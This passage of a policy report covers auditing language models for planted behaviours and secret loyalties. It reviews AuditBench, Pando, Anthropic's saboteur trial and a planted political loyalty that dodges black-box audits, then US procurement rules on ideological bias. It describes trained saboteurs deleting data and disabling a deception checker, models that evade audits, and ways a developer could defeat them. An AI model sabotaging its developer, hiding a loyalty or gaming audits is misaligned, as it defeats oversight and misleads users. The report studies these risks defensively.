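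*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) shows when questioning a model is enough. The researchers trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by a hidden rule based on up to four of ten facts. Some models learned to explain the rule truthfully, others learned to give a false explanation, and the rest were not trained to explain it. An AI investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict others. Guessing would get about half of them right.

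| Model's explanations | Ten decisions only | With prefilled explanations | With best white-box tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 73.0% | 81.8% | 79.4% |
| Untrained | 75.0% | 76.4% | 79.7% |
| False | 75.0% | 73.1% | 78.7% |

Asking the model to explain itself works best for the investigator when the explanation is truthful, but a false explanation makes the predictions slightly worse than having none. An auditor looking for covert influence can't assume that explanations are truthful, so the bottom row is the relevant one. The white-box advantage there is under four percentage points and came from only one family of tools, which estimate how much each fact in the input affects the decision. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit, much as in AuditBench.

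The test models may also distort the comparison. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 of the Pando models and found that planting the rule had damaged other abilities. The models scored 85.7 percent as well as the original in ordinary conversation, and another model could easily distinguish their reasoning from the original's. When Wang and colleagues retrained the same rules by a gentler method, the logit lens tended to improve most on the models that recovered most. They also found that, among 19 models from *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge.

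These correlations come from very small models, so they don't show that the logit lens would have done well on undamaged versions of AuditBench's models. AuditBench reports that the three retrained models it checked kept on average 95.4 percent of the original's ability to follow instructions, although they sometimes went off topic or made up facts about themselves. That much damage seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between white-box and black-box tools.

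AuditBench therefore supports the narrower conclusion that, with this investigator and these white-box tools, reading the activations helped less than running many varied inputs through a model whose format the auditor controlled. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether tools that help with planted behaviours also help with those that arise naturally.

### Anthropic's trial with overt saboteurs

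In January 2026, Anthropic tested the kind of audit it runs on its own models before release. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal Claude model to sabotage only Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or adding faults to code. Two other versions were benign. The researchers didn't train the saboteurs to resist auditing, so the test covers only the easier case of overt sabotage.

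Anthropic's version of Petri first produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. A human auditor, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for each of the three saboteurs and below 50 percent for each benign model. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32, or one time in ten if he knew there were three saboteurs, so this is encouraging evidence from a small trial.

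The evidence was obvious. In one transcript, an engineer asked a saboteur model to repair a crashing program that checks AI outputs for signs of deception. The model stopped the crashes by making the program search for nothing. Another saboteur model wrote in its private reasoning that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic.

Without the human auditor, the automated audit would have exposed only one saboteur. It scored individual transcripts correctly in almost every case, but its overall report and average scores did not flag the other two. Suppose ten transcripts out of 2,000 score 10 for misbehaviour and the rest score 2. The average is 2.04, almost the same as for a model with no bad transcripts. The auditor, an expert, closed this gap, which also appeared in AuditBench, by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself and finding the evidence there.

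The two benign models made the task harder by misbehaving more than Anthropic's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues write that the average scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs if the benign models had behaved as well as the released ones. But the saboteurs also damaged some coding projects unrelated to Anthropic, which made the task easier by giving the auditor more chances to catch them. He also had the advantage of knowing what kind of fault to look for, whereas AuditBench's investigator had to work out which behaviour the researchers had planted.

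The auditor still missed some evidence during the trial. When given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed", one saboteur model wrote that it planned to sabotage Anthropic by adding vulnerabilities. The prompt made the model write as somebody other than the assistant, much as sampling the user's turn does.

### When the developer does not cooperate

In both tests, the people who built the models wanted the audit to work. They let the investigator prefill answers, and in Anthropic's trial the auditor could also read the models' private reasoning. A developer hiding a loyalty has reason to refuse this access or to allow only a few questions. AuditBench's models conceal their behaviour, but neither test included anyone acting as a developer trying to conceal it.

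The developer could also use AuditBench to prepare for an audit. The tools and models are public so that other researchers can check and improve them, but a developer could run the tools on its own model before the audit and keep changing the training until they found nothing. Treutlein and colleagues raise the related possibility that a model could recognise an audit and behave well while it lasts, but they did not test for this.

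Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that planting a behaviour through brief, narrow training changes a small, readable part of the model, so their models may be easier to audit than ones that picked up a behaviour more gradually. A company that controls the whole of training could spread its influence across many stages, which may leave fainter traces.

The auditors in both tests also knew there was something to find. In AuditBench, the investigator's instructions were to identify a planted behaviour, and Anthropic's auditor knew that some of the five models might be saboteurs. An outside reviewer of a commercial model starts without that knowledge and has to decide when to stop looking. The reviewer would also have to show that somebody had chosen the behaviour, which neither test required.

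## A planted loyalty to one politician: audits with and without the training data

AuditBench's investigator never saw the data used to plant the behaviours. Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested audits with and without such data in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained several models to favour one politician and audited them with increasing amounts of information about the loyalty. Questioning the models exposed nothing until the auditor had the politician's name. An AI monitor given no information about the loyalty found planted examples in small samples of the training data.

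### How secret loyalties differ

A secret loyalty has to be deliberate as well as undisclosed. As far as outsiders can tell, Grok 4's searches for Musk's views don't meet that definition. The 2026 research agenda *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* treats such loyalties as a distinct threat. According to Forethought's summary, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, they vary in how widely they activate and how freely the model chooses its actions. The table gives an invented example of each combination.

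| | Action fixed in advance | Model chooses the action |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow trigger | After a secret phrase, the model adds a particular flaw to a program | After a secret phrase, the model looks for ways to help its principal |
| Any suitable situation | The model recommends the principal's products whenever a user asks what to buy | The model considers in every conversation whether and how to help its principal |

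The top left example is an ordinary backdoor, a set response to a set trigger. Some detection tools look for backdoors by searching for a very small change to the input that reliably changes the output. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that these tools may fail if the model decides for itself when to act, because there is no fixed trigger to find. However, a model like the one at the bottom right would have to weigh its principal's interests even in conversations where it doesn't act on them, and its activations might show this.

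The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted lies between these extremes. If a user has extreme views and wants to act on them in a way that would help the chosen politician, the model encourages the user, even towards political violence. Otherwise it behaves like a normal assistant. The trigger is a kind of user rather than a phrase, but the researchers decided in advance how the model would respond.

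They planted the loyalty in versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. Each model showed the loyalty in about 70 percent of test conversations that met the conditions, and in at most 1 of 100 conversations where an extreme user supported a different politician.

### Five levels of knowledge

The researchers gave the auditor one of five levels of information. At each level they tried five fixed black-box tests: direct questions, two forms of prefilling, plain text completion, and letting the model write the user's turns. For each test they ran ten prompts three times, which gave 30 answers per model. The table includes a fourth model, a less selective version of the one with 7 billion weights.

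| Level | What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate for any test and model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | The same, plus the condition that activates this loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | The same as level 2, plus the politician | 17% |
| 5 | Both the condition and the politician | 33% |

The 17 percent is 5 of the 30 answers the 7-billion-weight model gave when asked directly. In nine of the 20 combinations of test and model, the auditor still found nothing, even knowing who the politician was. Level 5 checks for a loyalty the auditor already knows about, so Lamerton and Roger don't treat it as a realistic audit.

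Knowing the politician's name helped the auditor more than knowing the condition. This is mildly encouraging, because an auditor can list the people and organisations a model might serve more easily than every situation in which it might serve them.

An answer counted as an admission only if it named the politician, described the right kind of user and said that the model would encourage extreme acts. A model that named the right politician but made up the condition would have scored zero, even though a real auditor could have used that name in the next round of questions.

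### What 0 of 30 leaves possible

A test can work some of the time and still produce 30 failures in a row. If it exposed the loyalty in 5 percent of attempts, the chance of missing it every time would be:

0.95³⁰ ≈ 21 percent

The 95 percent confidence interval for 0 of 30 is 0 to 11 percent. Combining the five tests gives 0 of 150 for each model, with an interval of 0 to 2 percent. The true uncertainty is probably a little greater, because the 150 answers came from only 50 prompts and repeated answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. Even a 2 percent success rate would be useful to an auditor who could make thousands of attempts and recognise a rare success.

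An earlier online version, *narrow secret loyalty dodges black box audits*, used only ten answers per combination, and direct questions found nothing at any level. If the true success rate were 17 percent, ten attempts would all fail about one time in six. But direct questions failed on all four models in that version, which would be unlikely at the later paper's rates, so the models or prompts may also have changed.

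The rates may also be low partly because the loyalty seldom appeared outside the researchers' own test conversations. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge this and suggest that an attacker with more resources could make the loyalty more reliable. It is unclear whether that would help the attacker, since an auditor would also have more chances to see the loyalty. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for broad auditor access, funded the work and has an interest in showing that black-box tests are not enough. The paper reports its counts for every test and level, so readers can judge the strength of the evidence.

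### Untrained controls

Lamerton and Roger also ran Petri, the automated tester, 20 times on each model at each level. Its scores mostly failed to separate the loyal models from the original Qwen models until it was given both the politician and the condition.

With both pieces of information, the researchers saw the loyalty in 8 of 20 audits of the smallest model, 10 of the middle one and 8 of the largest. Their audits of the original models cast doubt on these detections. The original 1.5-billion-weight model, which had no planted loyalty, gave loyal-looking answers in 14 of 20 audits.

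The likely reason is that Petri was playing an angry supporter of the politician and asking for help with something drastic, and a small model with weak safeguards may help anyone who asks. The same answer can therefore come from a secret loyalty or from a general willingness to help. An auditor who tested only the loyal model would be right by luck, because the same method applied to the original model would lead them to accuse its developer of planting a loyalty that did not exist.

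Confessions can mislead in the same way. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor that didn't know which trait to look for questioned AuditBench's models and the original Llama. When the prompt forbade the model from denying that it had a goal, the auditor rarely concluded that the original Llama had none. It often reported a vague, harmless-sounding goal instead.

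For a commercial model, the closest thing to an untrained control is an earlier checkpoint, and usually only the developer has one. An auditor should therefore ask for checkpoints as well as the finished model. If the training that planted the loyalty began before the checkpoint, though, both versions may have it.

### Changing only the politician

A second control keeps the model the same and changes the politician's name. When Lamerton and Roger gave the auditor full information, the fixed tests exposed loyalty to the chosen politician in 9 of 50 answers, compared with 2 to 4 of 50 for each of four other names. The confidence intervals overlap, so this is only modest evidence. Three of Petri's four scores also separated the chosen politician from the others, but only when Petri was given the condition.

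The less selective model showed its loyal behaviour in 9 of 17 conversations about one politician who resembled the chosen one, and in none of 11 about another. An auditor who compared the chosen politician only with close allies could conclude that the model treats everyone alike. Including rivals and people from other countries would be safer.

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* recommends building sets of tests for particular principals, covering many situations where a loyalty might appear. To test for loyalty to a technology company, for instance, an auditor could ask for buying advice, a summary of a lawsuit, comments on a proposed law and a security review of some code, then repeat each request with a competitor's name. One type of question would not be enough, because a loyal model might recommend products fairly but play down the lawsuit.

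### Monitoring the training data

The researchers also trained three models with 7 billion weights each on planted conversations mixed with ordinary ones from WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with AI. They took 100 random conversations from each mix and asked Claude Haiku 4.5, the same small model that AuditBench used, to rate how concerning each conversation was as training data. They did not mention a politician or the possibility of a loyalty.

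| Planted share of the data | Loyalty shown when the conditions were met | Best fixed test when the auditor knew the politician | Planted examples among those with the top rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 1 of 30 | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 1 of 30 | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0 of 30 | 1 of 3 |

With so few examples, the percentages are very uncertain. The 95 percent intervals are 36 to 92 percent for 5 of 7, 23 to 88 percent for 3 of 5, and 6 to 79 percent for 1 of 3. These intervals overlap too much to establish that the monitor became less precise as the planted share fell, although Lamerton and Roger describe the results that way.

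The counts are better evidence that the monitor was doing more than guessing. Seven conversations picked at random from the first mix would include at least five planted ones only about once in 2,000 tries. The result for the last mix is weaker evidence, since three random picks would include a planted conversation about one time in 11.

One clear example is enough to start an investigation, so an auditor doesn't need a precise percentage. The planted conversations contain practical guidance for political violence, and the earlier version of the paper argues that such a conversation would have no innocent explanation in data used to tune an assistant. That is slightly overstated, since someone could have added a file of safety tests by mistake, but an auditor would still want to know how the conversation got there.

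The monitor missed many planted conversations. Three samples of this kind would contain about 22 on average, and the monitor gave the top rating to nine. It also gave that rating to six ordinary conversations, about 2 percent of those in the samples. In the mix with the smallest planted share, both false alarms were WildChat conversations with explicit content.

Suppose someone hides 1,000 planted conversations among a million. A random sample of 100 would contain none of them 90 percent of the time, so the monitor would have to read the whole dataset. If the rates above held at this scale, it would give its top rating to about 400 planted conversations and 20,000 ordinary ones. A person reading these top-rated conversations in random order would read about 50, on average, to find a planted one, which is perhaps a day's work.

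This estimate assumes that the planted examples are as blatant as Lamerton and Roger's. Examples meant to make a model's news summaries slightly kinder to one government might look like ordinary journalism and get low ratings. Some training data can also carry traits that its visible content does not show, as *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains. The guide *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends combining data and model audits in most cases.

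The auditor also needs the complete training data, and proof of training data could help confirm that none is missing. Even then, the auditor cannot tell from a suspicious conversation whether the developer, a single employee or an intruder put it there.

### Searching without the training data

An auditor who can't see the data can still test suspected loyalties one at a time. Lamerton and Roger suggest running the fully informed audit for every pairing of a possible principal with a possible condition. With 100 principals, 50 conditions and 20 runs for each pairing, this would require:

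100 × 50 × 20 = 100,000 conversations

At five minutes per conversation, one person would need about four working years to read them all. An AI judge would be much faster, but when the researchers checked the answers it flagged in the fixed tests, about a third were false positives.

The search produces some of its own matched controls, because the auditor can compare one principal with the other 99 under each condition. Adding an untrained control would double the number of conversations. A statistical test with the usual 5 percent false alarm rate would also flag about 250 of the 5,000 pairings by chance, and each would need another round of testing.

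An audit that tests the correct pairing might still miss the loyalty. With full information, 20 Petri audits found the loyalty three times in the model trained on the 6.25 percent mix and never in the other two models from the table above, so the full search would probably have cleared both.

Testing only the names takes less work. The five fixed tests require 150 short answers per principal, or 15,000 for 100 principals. When the auditor had the right name, these tests exposed the loyalty between five and nine times in each of the four main models, but at most once in each of the three models trained on mixed data. The people who checked the answers knew exactly what the loyalty was, which an auditor in the field would not.

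A threat model (an assessment of who could plant a loyalty and what they would gain) can narrow the search. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that the list of plausible principals is long but finite, whereas a backdoor's trigger could be almost anything. An agency that plans to use a chatbot in trade talks might start with the developer, the developer's home government and the countries it will negotiate with. With ten principals, ten conditions and 20 runs each, the search falls to 2,000 conversations.

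Auditors can also rank suspects by access. *how much should we worry about secretly loyal ais* forecasts that several states will secretly have insiders at leading AI companies by the time AI research is automated, which would put states near the top of the list. An auditor who relies on this forecast could leave out the real principal. A short list is also more likely to miss a single politician than a major government.

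### Later tests with more access

Lamerton and Roger did no white-box tests on their models, but they encourage other researchers to try. Related work gives some reason to think such tests could help. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) found that access to a model's activations improved lie detection more than extra examples or computing power did, and that nearly all of the gain came from a single layer. This result may not carry over to planted loyalties, which may leave quite different traces than lies do.

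*LoyalLens*, a July 2026 hackathon project by the developer 2vane, did look for loyalties. 2vane trained small models to favour fictional principals and compared them with controls trained on almost identical data. A simple classifier perfectly separated the loyal models' activations from the controls', even on prompts that never mentioned the principal. The project reports this for two model families, including Qwen2.5, which Lamerton and Roger used.

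2vane contrasts the classifier's perfect score with the 0 percent that black-box audits achieved, but the tasks were not equally hard. The classifier needs a matched control model whose training answers differ from the loyal model's by only about 120 words or word fragments. An auditor of a commercial model would have such a control only if the developer made one, and the developer would have to know which training answers to change. A classifier for one principal also did not work for another. The results are self-reported and come from very small models.

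*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that doesn't need such a matched pair. The auditor writes obvious examples of a suspected behaviour and trains the model on them, but lets the training change only a small part of what it normally would, typically 3 to 25 percent. A model that already has the behaviour tends to pick it up faster than one that doesn't. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, and a developer could allow this training through an online service without handing over the weights.

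The method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the Qwen3 model they were built on, using examples that were related to the planted behaviours but did not match them exactly. None of the seven had a loyalty to a principal, and the researchers chose models that showed their behaviour clearly. Kane and colleagues say they have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit. If the method worked for loyalties, an auditor could train the model on examples favouring each suspected principal in turn and see which set it learned unusually quickly. The search above would then involve 100 principals instead of 5,000 pairings.

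An audit's success can also depend on how researchers built the test model, as in AuditBench. Wang and colleagues planted biases in models that answer clinical questions and found that black-box audits worked much better when a model mentioned its bias in its written reasoning. Lamerton and Roger planted one narrow loyalty in fairly small models, so their detection rates may not apply to larger models or to loyalties planted in other ways.

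## United States purchasing rules on undisclosed ideological judgments

An outside auditor usually has to ask a developer for prompts, test results and training data, but a large customer can make disclosing them a condition of the sale. The US federal government has had rules of this kind since 2025, meant to keep agencies from buying language models that contain undisclosed ideological judgments.

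### The order and the memorandum

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on 23 July 2025. The order, the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows agency heads to buy only large language models developed in line with two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty.
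- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, except where the user has asked for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user".

The second principle comes close to a ban on covert value influence, because it covers deliberate choices that affect outputs but exempts those that users know about. The exception applies when a user prompts the slant, such as by asking for a speech in favour of a tax cut, or can see it, as with a chatbot openly labelled as conservative.

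The order binds executive and military departments, independent agencies and wholly owned government corporations, but not Congress or the courts. It applies to developers only through their government contracts, so a company can still sell a slanted chatbot to the public, subject to any state or European audit law. The order gives nobody outside the government a right to enforce it in court.

In December 2025, the president's budget office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025). The memorandum covers any language model that an agency buys, except in national security systems, where it only encourages compliance. Agencies that use a model under a free, open-source licence should make their own checks. The memorandum gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and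 it expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Agencies should change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and should do so before using any option to extend them. This matters because many agencies had already bought models. By December 2025, 43 had signed up for cheap licences from the main developers, some at $1 or less, according to Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025).

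### What agencies must and may ask for

The memorandum requires agencies to request a minimum set of information from every vendor and allows them to request a longer list if they think they need it.

| | What the agency requests | What it could reveal about a hidden judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Must | Acceptable use policy | Subjects or uses that the developer forbids |
| Must | Model, system or data card, a summary of training, risks and test scores | A general bias, if the developer reports one |
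| Must | User guides and a way to send feedback | Only what a user has already noticed |
| May | System prompts | A slant written in ordinary language |
| May | Training steps that affect factual accuracy, training done abroad, and changes made to comply with another government's rules | A deliberate choice, if the vendor describes it |
| May | Types of output that filters restrict | Blocked subjects |
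| May | Results and methods of bias tests, such as paired political questions | Unequal treatment on the subjects tested |
| May | Prompts, filters or training added by a vendor that did not develop the model | Influence added after the model left its developer |

The order lists the system prompt first among the documents a vendor can disclose to be transparent about ideological judgments, but OMB put it on the optional list. Both texts discourage agencies from demanding model weights or other sensitive technical data where they can avoid it. Neither list includes the training data, only descriptions of it. An agency that asks for everything listed therefore gets part of the material around the model, plus the ability to question the model like any other customer. It could not use the AI monitor that found Lamerton and Roger's planted conversations, because it would not have the training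 data for the monitor to read.

The required documents may also contain very little. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) objects that OMB set no minimum level of detail for the cards and lets vendors evaluate themselves. She notes that xAI's updated card for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias". A vendor could formally meet the minimum requirements with a card like that.

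### Penalties and the 2026 contract clause

If a vendor breaches the principles and does not correct the fault within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system. OMB also wants contracts to describe the disclosure requirements as material to eligibility and payment. According to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause*, that wording could expose vendors to the False Claims Act, under which a company can owe triple damages and a penalty for each false invoice.

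The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, spent much of 2026 writing a standard AI clause. Its June draft banned contractors from introducing partisan or ideological bias through training data, fine-tuning, retrieved documents or system prompts. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had major objections to the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles".

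GSA issued the final clause on 28 September and put it into effect on 19 October. The clause replaced the explicit ban with a duty to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). The executive order still applies to the agencies, and contractors must still supply documents and testing methods related to the principles on request, as FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* reports.

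Some of the new terms could help an agency find covert influence. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* and MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describe these:

- The government may run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend a model at any time.
- The contractor must report a material change that materially increases bias within seven days, and a material violation within 72 hours of learning of it.
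- A model that searches or reasons in steps must give users a summary of the steps it records. A log of this kind exposed Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions.
- The contractor must disclose whether anyone modified the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements.

Contractors do not have to pass the rules on foreign control down to suppliers of "fully open" models. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that the definition of "fully open" requires public code and datasets as well as weights. Olmo 3 appears to qualify, but Qwen does not because its training data is private.

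The clause also caps what a vendor can owe for removing a system at 25 percent of the value of the affected order. According to Hickok, xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for $0.42 per agency, so the cap on an order of that size would be about 10 cents. Losing government business or facing a False Claims Act case would deter vendors much more.

There is little evidence that the government has used these penalties. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told senators that the repercussions for selling the government an inaccurate model were "pretty harsh". Hickok wrote in March 2026 that the administration had not acted on a complaint from civil society groups, including her own, that Grok violated the order. The groups cited Grok's answers about "white genocide" and answers that questioned the Holocaust death toll. Meanwhile the government was expanding Grok's use, including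 on a Defense Department platform available to more than 3 million people.

The complaint does not prove a breach, because the answers came from Grok's public version and the government's version may have different instructions. Some defence uses may also fall under the national security exemption. But agencies could have tested their own version, and Hickok notes that the public cannot see the results of any such test. It is unclear whether any agency has penalised a vendor under the principles since then.

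### An example: a hidden instruction about tariffs

Suppose a company builds a research assistant on another developer's model and sells it to a federal agency that studies trade. The company adds a line to the system prompt, which the agency's staff cannot see: "When tariffs come up, make the case for them look stronger."

If tariffs count as a partisan or ideological subject, the line breaches the second principle, because staff did not ask for the slant and cannot readily see it. The company could reply that tariffs are a question of economics, but it would then have difficulty showing that the line meets the first principle, which requires objectivity.

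When the agency requests only the minimum documents, it does not see the instruction the company added. The original developer wrote the model card before the instruction existed, and there is no reason for a user guide to mention it.

The optional list covers the line twice, under system prompts and under changes made by a vendor that did not develop the model. The rules work best when the agency asks and the company answers honestly, because any official who reads the prompt will understand the problem. But the company could leave the line out of the copy it hands over, and the memorandum provides no way to check that a disclosed prompt is complete or in use. Omitting the line would increase the company's legal risk but would not make the line easier to find.

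The agency could also find the slant by testing. It might ask the system for the strongest arguments for and against a tariff and compare the answers. This works only if the agency tests tariffs. If tariffs are on a list of 200 subjects and the agency picks 20 at random, it has a 10 percent chance of including them. The original developer's bias tests would not help, since the developer ran them without the line added to the prompt. Finding a slant would not reveal its cause, but it would give the agency a reason to demand the prompt.

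Once the assistant is in use, an economist on the staff might notice that its summaries lean one way. Hickok points out that the required feedback channel usually leads to the vendor, which in this case wrote the line. OMB also requires agencies to set up their own process for staff to report violations. Both routes depend on someone noticing the bias, and a summary that only puts the arguments for tariffs first may look normal.

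If the company adds the instruction six months after the sale, GSA's clause requires it to report the change within a week if the increase in bias is material. A company hiding the instruction is unlikely to report it. The summary of recorded steps might show that the assistant searched a steel lobby's website, but not necessarily the instruction to search it.

If the original developer planted the preference instead, the company selling the assistant may not know about it. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that contractors can be responsible for models they do not control while relying on the developer for the required disclosures. If the developer trained the preference into the weights, the prompt would not reveal it, and the agency would have to rely mainly on its own tests.

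Finally, the company might disclose the line to an official who doesn't object, perhaps because the administration supports tariffs. The order lets vendors meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents, but it does not require that these reach the staff who use the model. The line could stay in a purchasing file, and the economists reading the summaries would then not know about the influence.

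### Disclosure without a required viewpoint

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, argues for disclosure in *AI Transparency*. Its example is Google's image generator, which in February 2024 depicted the Founding Fathers as black women. People caught this because the historical facts were obvious. A similar preference in answers about policy could go unnoticed, since readers have no agreed answer to compare them with.

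The institute wants the government to use purchasing rules to encourage developers to publish the values and objectives they build into their models. It argues that the public should know "where AI companies set the ideological dial", but that the government should not decide this. With this information, customers could choose another product, and courts would have a record of what the company intended.

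Some of the institute's evidence of deliberate bias is weak. After a user suggested that OpenAI should bias ChatGPT towards "better policies", Sam Altman, its chief executive, replied "thanks for the feature request; we'll do it". He could easily have been joking. The argument for disclosure doesn't depend on this exchange, because people have a reason to want to know a product's values even if most developers are honest. A bigger problem is that the federal rules fall far short of what the institute wants. The documents go to the purchasing agency, and the memorandum doesn't require the agency to publish them.

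### Who decides what is ideological

Neither the order nor the memorandum defines "ideological". The order's only detailed example is DEI, which it says includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. A model that accurately summarises research on unconscious bias might satisfy the first principle, but a hostile official might still decide that it violates the second. OMB left out the words "such as DEI" when it restated the principle, which makes the wording more even-handed, but a memorandum cannot amend the order. GSA's phrase "unsolicited ideological content" is also vague. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told FedScoop that it "could mean very different things to different people".

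A vendor may still have to guess even if it discloses its instructions in full. The order gives some support to disclosure as a way to comply, because it describes the second principle as a requirement "to be transparent about ideological judgments". But the exception for visible judgments appears only in the sentence about what developers encode. The sentence before it requires models to be neutral, without any exception. An official who disliked a vendor's fully disclosed values could rely on that sentence, and a vendor that wanted the contract might change the values instead of arguing.

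The more serious objection is that the government could use the rules to press its own values on vendors. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that even the softer October clause leaves "a little bit of room" for an official to try to coerce a vendor, though less than the earlier drafts did.

A dispute with Anthropic shows that a vendor can lose its federal business over values it has stated openly. The company refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans (FedScoop, *GSA extends comments on sweeping AI clause after industry pushback*). The administration then ordered agencies to stop using Claude, and GSA terminated the company's government-wide agreement, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026). GSA's March draft would have barred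 any vendor's model from refusing a request because of the vendor's own policies. The dispute was about permitted uses, not political opinions, so it doesn't show that officials have demanded a slant.

Defenders of the rule can fairly say that every customer decides what to buy, and that an agency has good reason to reject a model that misleads its staff. The time allowed to correct a fault and the "reasonable efforts" standard also protect vendors from sudden penalties. These safeguards work less well if the government applies the rule selectively. The lack of action on Grok by March 2026 could reflect selective enforcement, or slow enforcement in general.

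### Loyalty to the executive branch

Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue in an essay for the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US think tank, that the executive branch has every reason to look for AI models' secret loyalties to an AI company or a foreign state, because these would work against it. It has no such reason to look for loyalties to itself, and the bodies best placed to test models for the government, such as CAISI and the National Security Agency, are part of the executive branch.

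The executive branch also has power over the companies. The Pentagon signed agreements with four AI developers in 2025, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department controls export licences for chips, and the Justice Department can bring antitrust cases. A company that depends on officials may try to anticipate what they want, so they would not need to ask for a loyalty. A second version of the essay, FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, adds that the access an evaluator needs to check a model can also be used to shape it.

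OMB's optional list includes changes made to comply with the rules of any government "other than the U.S. Federal Government", and GSA's clause covers requests from foreign governments. Neither requires a vendor to disclose a change that a US official requested.

The essay overstates some points. FAI describes the executive's evaluations as classified, but CAISI published its results on DeepSeek and Kimi. The executive branch also doesn't have a single, permanent set of interests. A new president would have a strong motive to find an AI system's loyalty to the previous one, though perhaps only after it had influenced years of government work. The essay offers no evidence that an official has ever asked for such a loyalty. Its main precedent is the Biden administration's pressure on social media companies to remove posts. Lower courts thought this pressure was probably unconstitutional, but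 the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether it was constitutional.

FAI proposes that Congress have the GAO, its own audit office, or a new body that the president does not control test the AI models that the government uses. Dillingham and colleagues also suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995. The evaluator would have legal authority to test the models and would report to Congress, in public where possible.

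An evaluator outside the executive branch would be a real improvement, because it would have less to lose by reporting that an AI system is loyal to the president. It would still be subject to politics. If the president's party held a majority in Congress, that majority might not want to fund the search or publicise the result. The president could also veto the bill creating the evaluator.

The evaluator could start with a short list of people and groups the model might secretly favor, such as the president, senior officials and their party, and run matched controls with their opponents' names. But Lamerton and Roger's black-box tests mostly failed even when the auditor knew the right politician, so permission to question the model would not be enough. The law should guarantee access to weights, earlier checkpoints and training data, which the purchasing rules avoid or leave out. The evaluator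 should also test the versions that agencies use. In the meantime, FAI wants independent researchers to test commercial models. This would cover most of what congressional offices use but could miss a loyalty added only to a government version.

FAI also expects companies to welcome such audits, because they could truthfully tell an official that an audit would detect a planted loyalty. Nobody can promise that yet, since most audits of AuditBench's hardest models failed. Even a modest chance of detection might still deter an official who feared that exposure would end their career.

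Congress could also take a smaller step and require vendors to report any change to a model's values that a US official requests. The reports would have to go to Congress or the GAO, because a vendor is unlikely to report pressure to the agency applying it.

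## Confidential audits inside frontier AI companies

Federal purchasing rules give officials access to some of a vendor's documents, but seldom to its models' weights or training data. An auditor working inside the company could examine both, interview the staff, and publish conclusions without revealing the confidential material behind them. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee. Both companies have since signed agreements, but the terms differ widely.

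### The January 2026 proposal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for such audits. It covers companies whose general-purpose AI is at most a year behind the best. Private auditors would check these companies' claims about safety and security, and governments would set minimum standards and punish negligent auditors. Several of its authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and would probably gain work from the plan.

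The plan sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditor has to take on trust.

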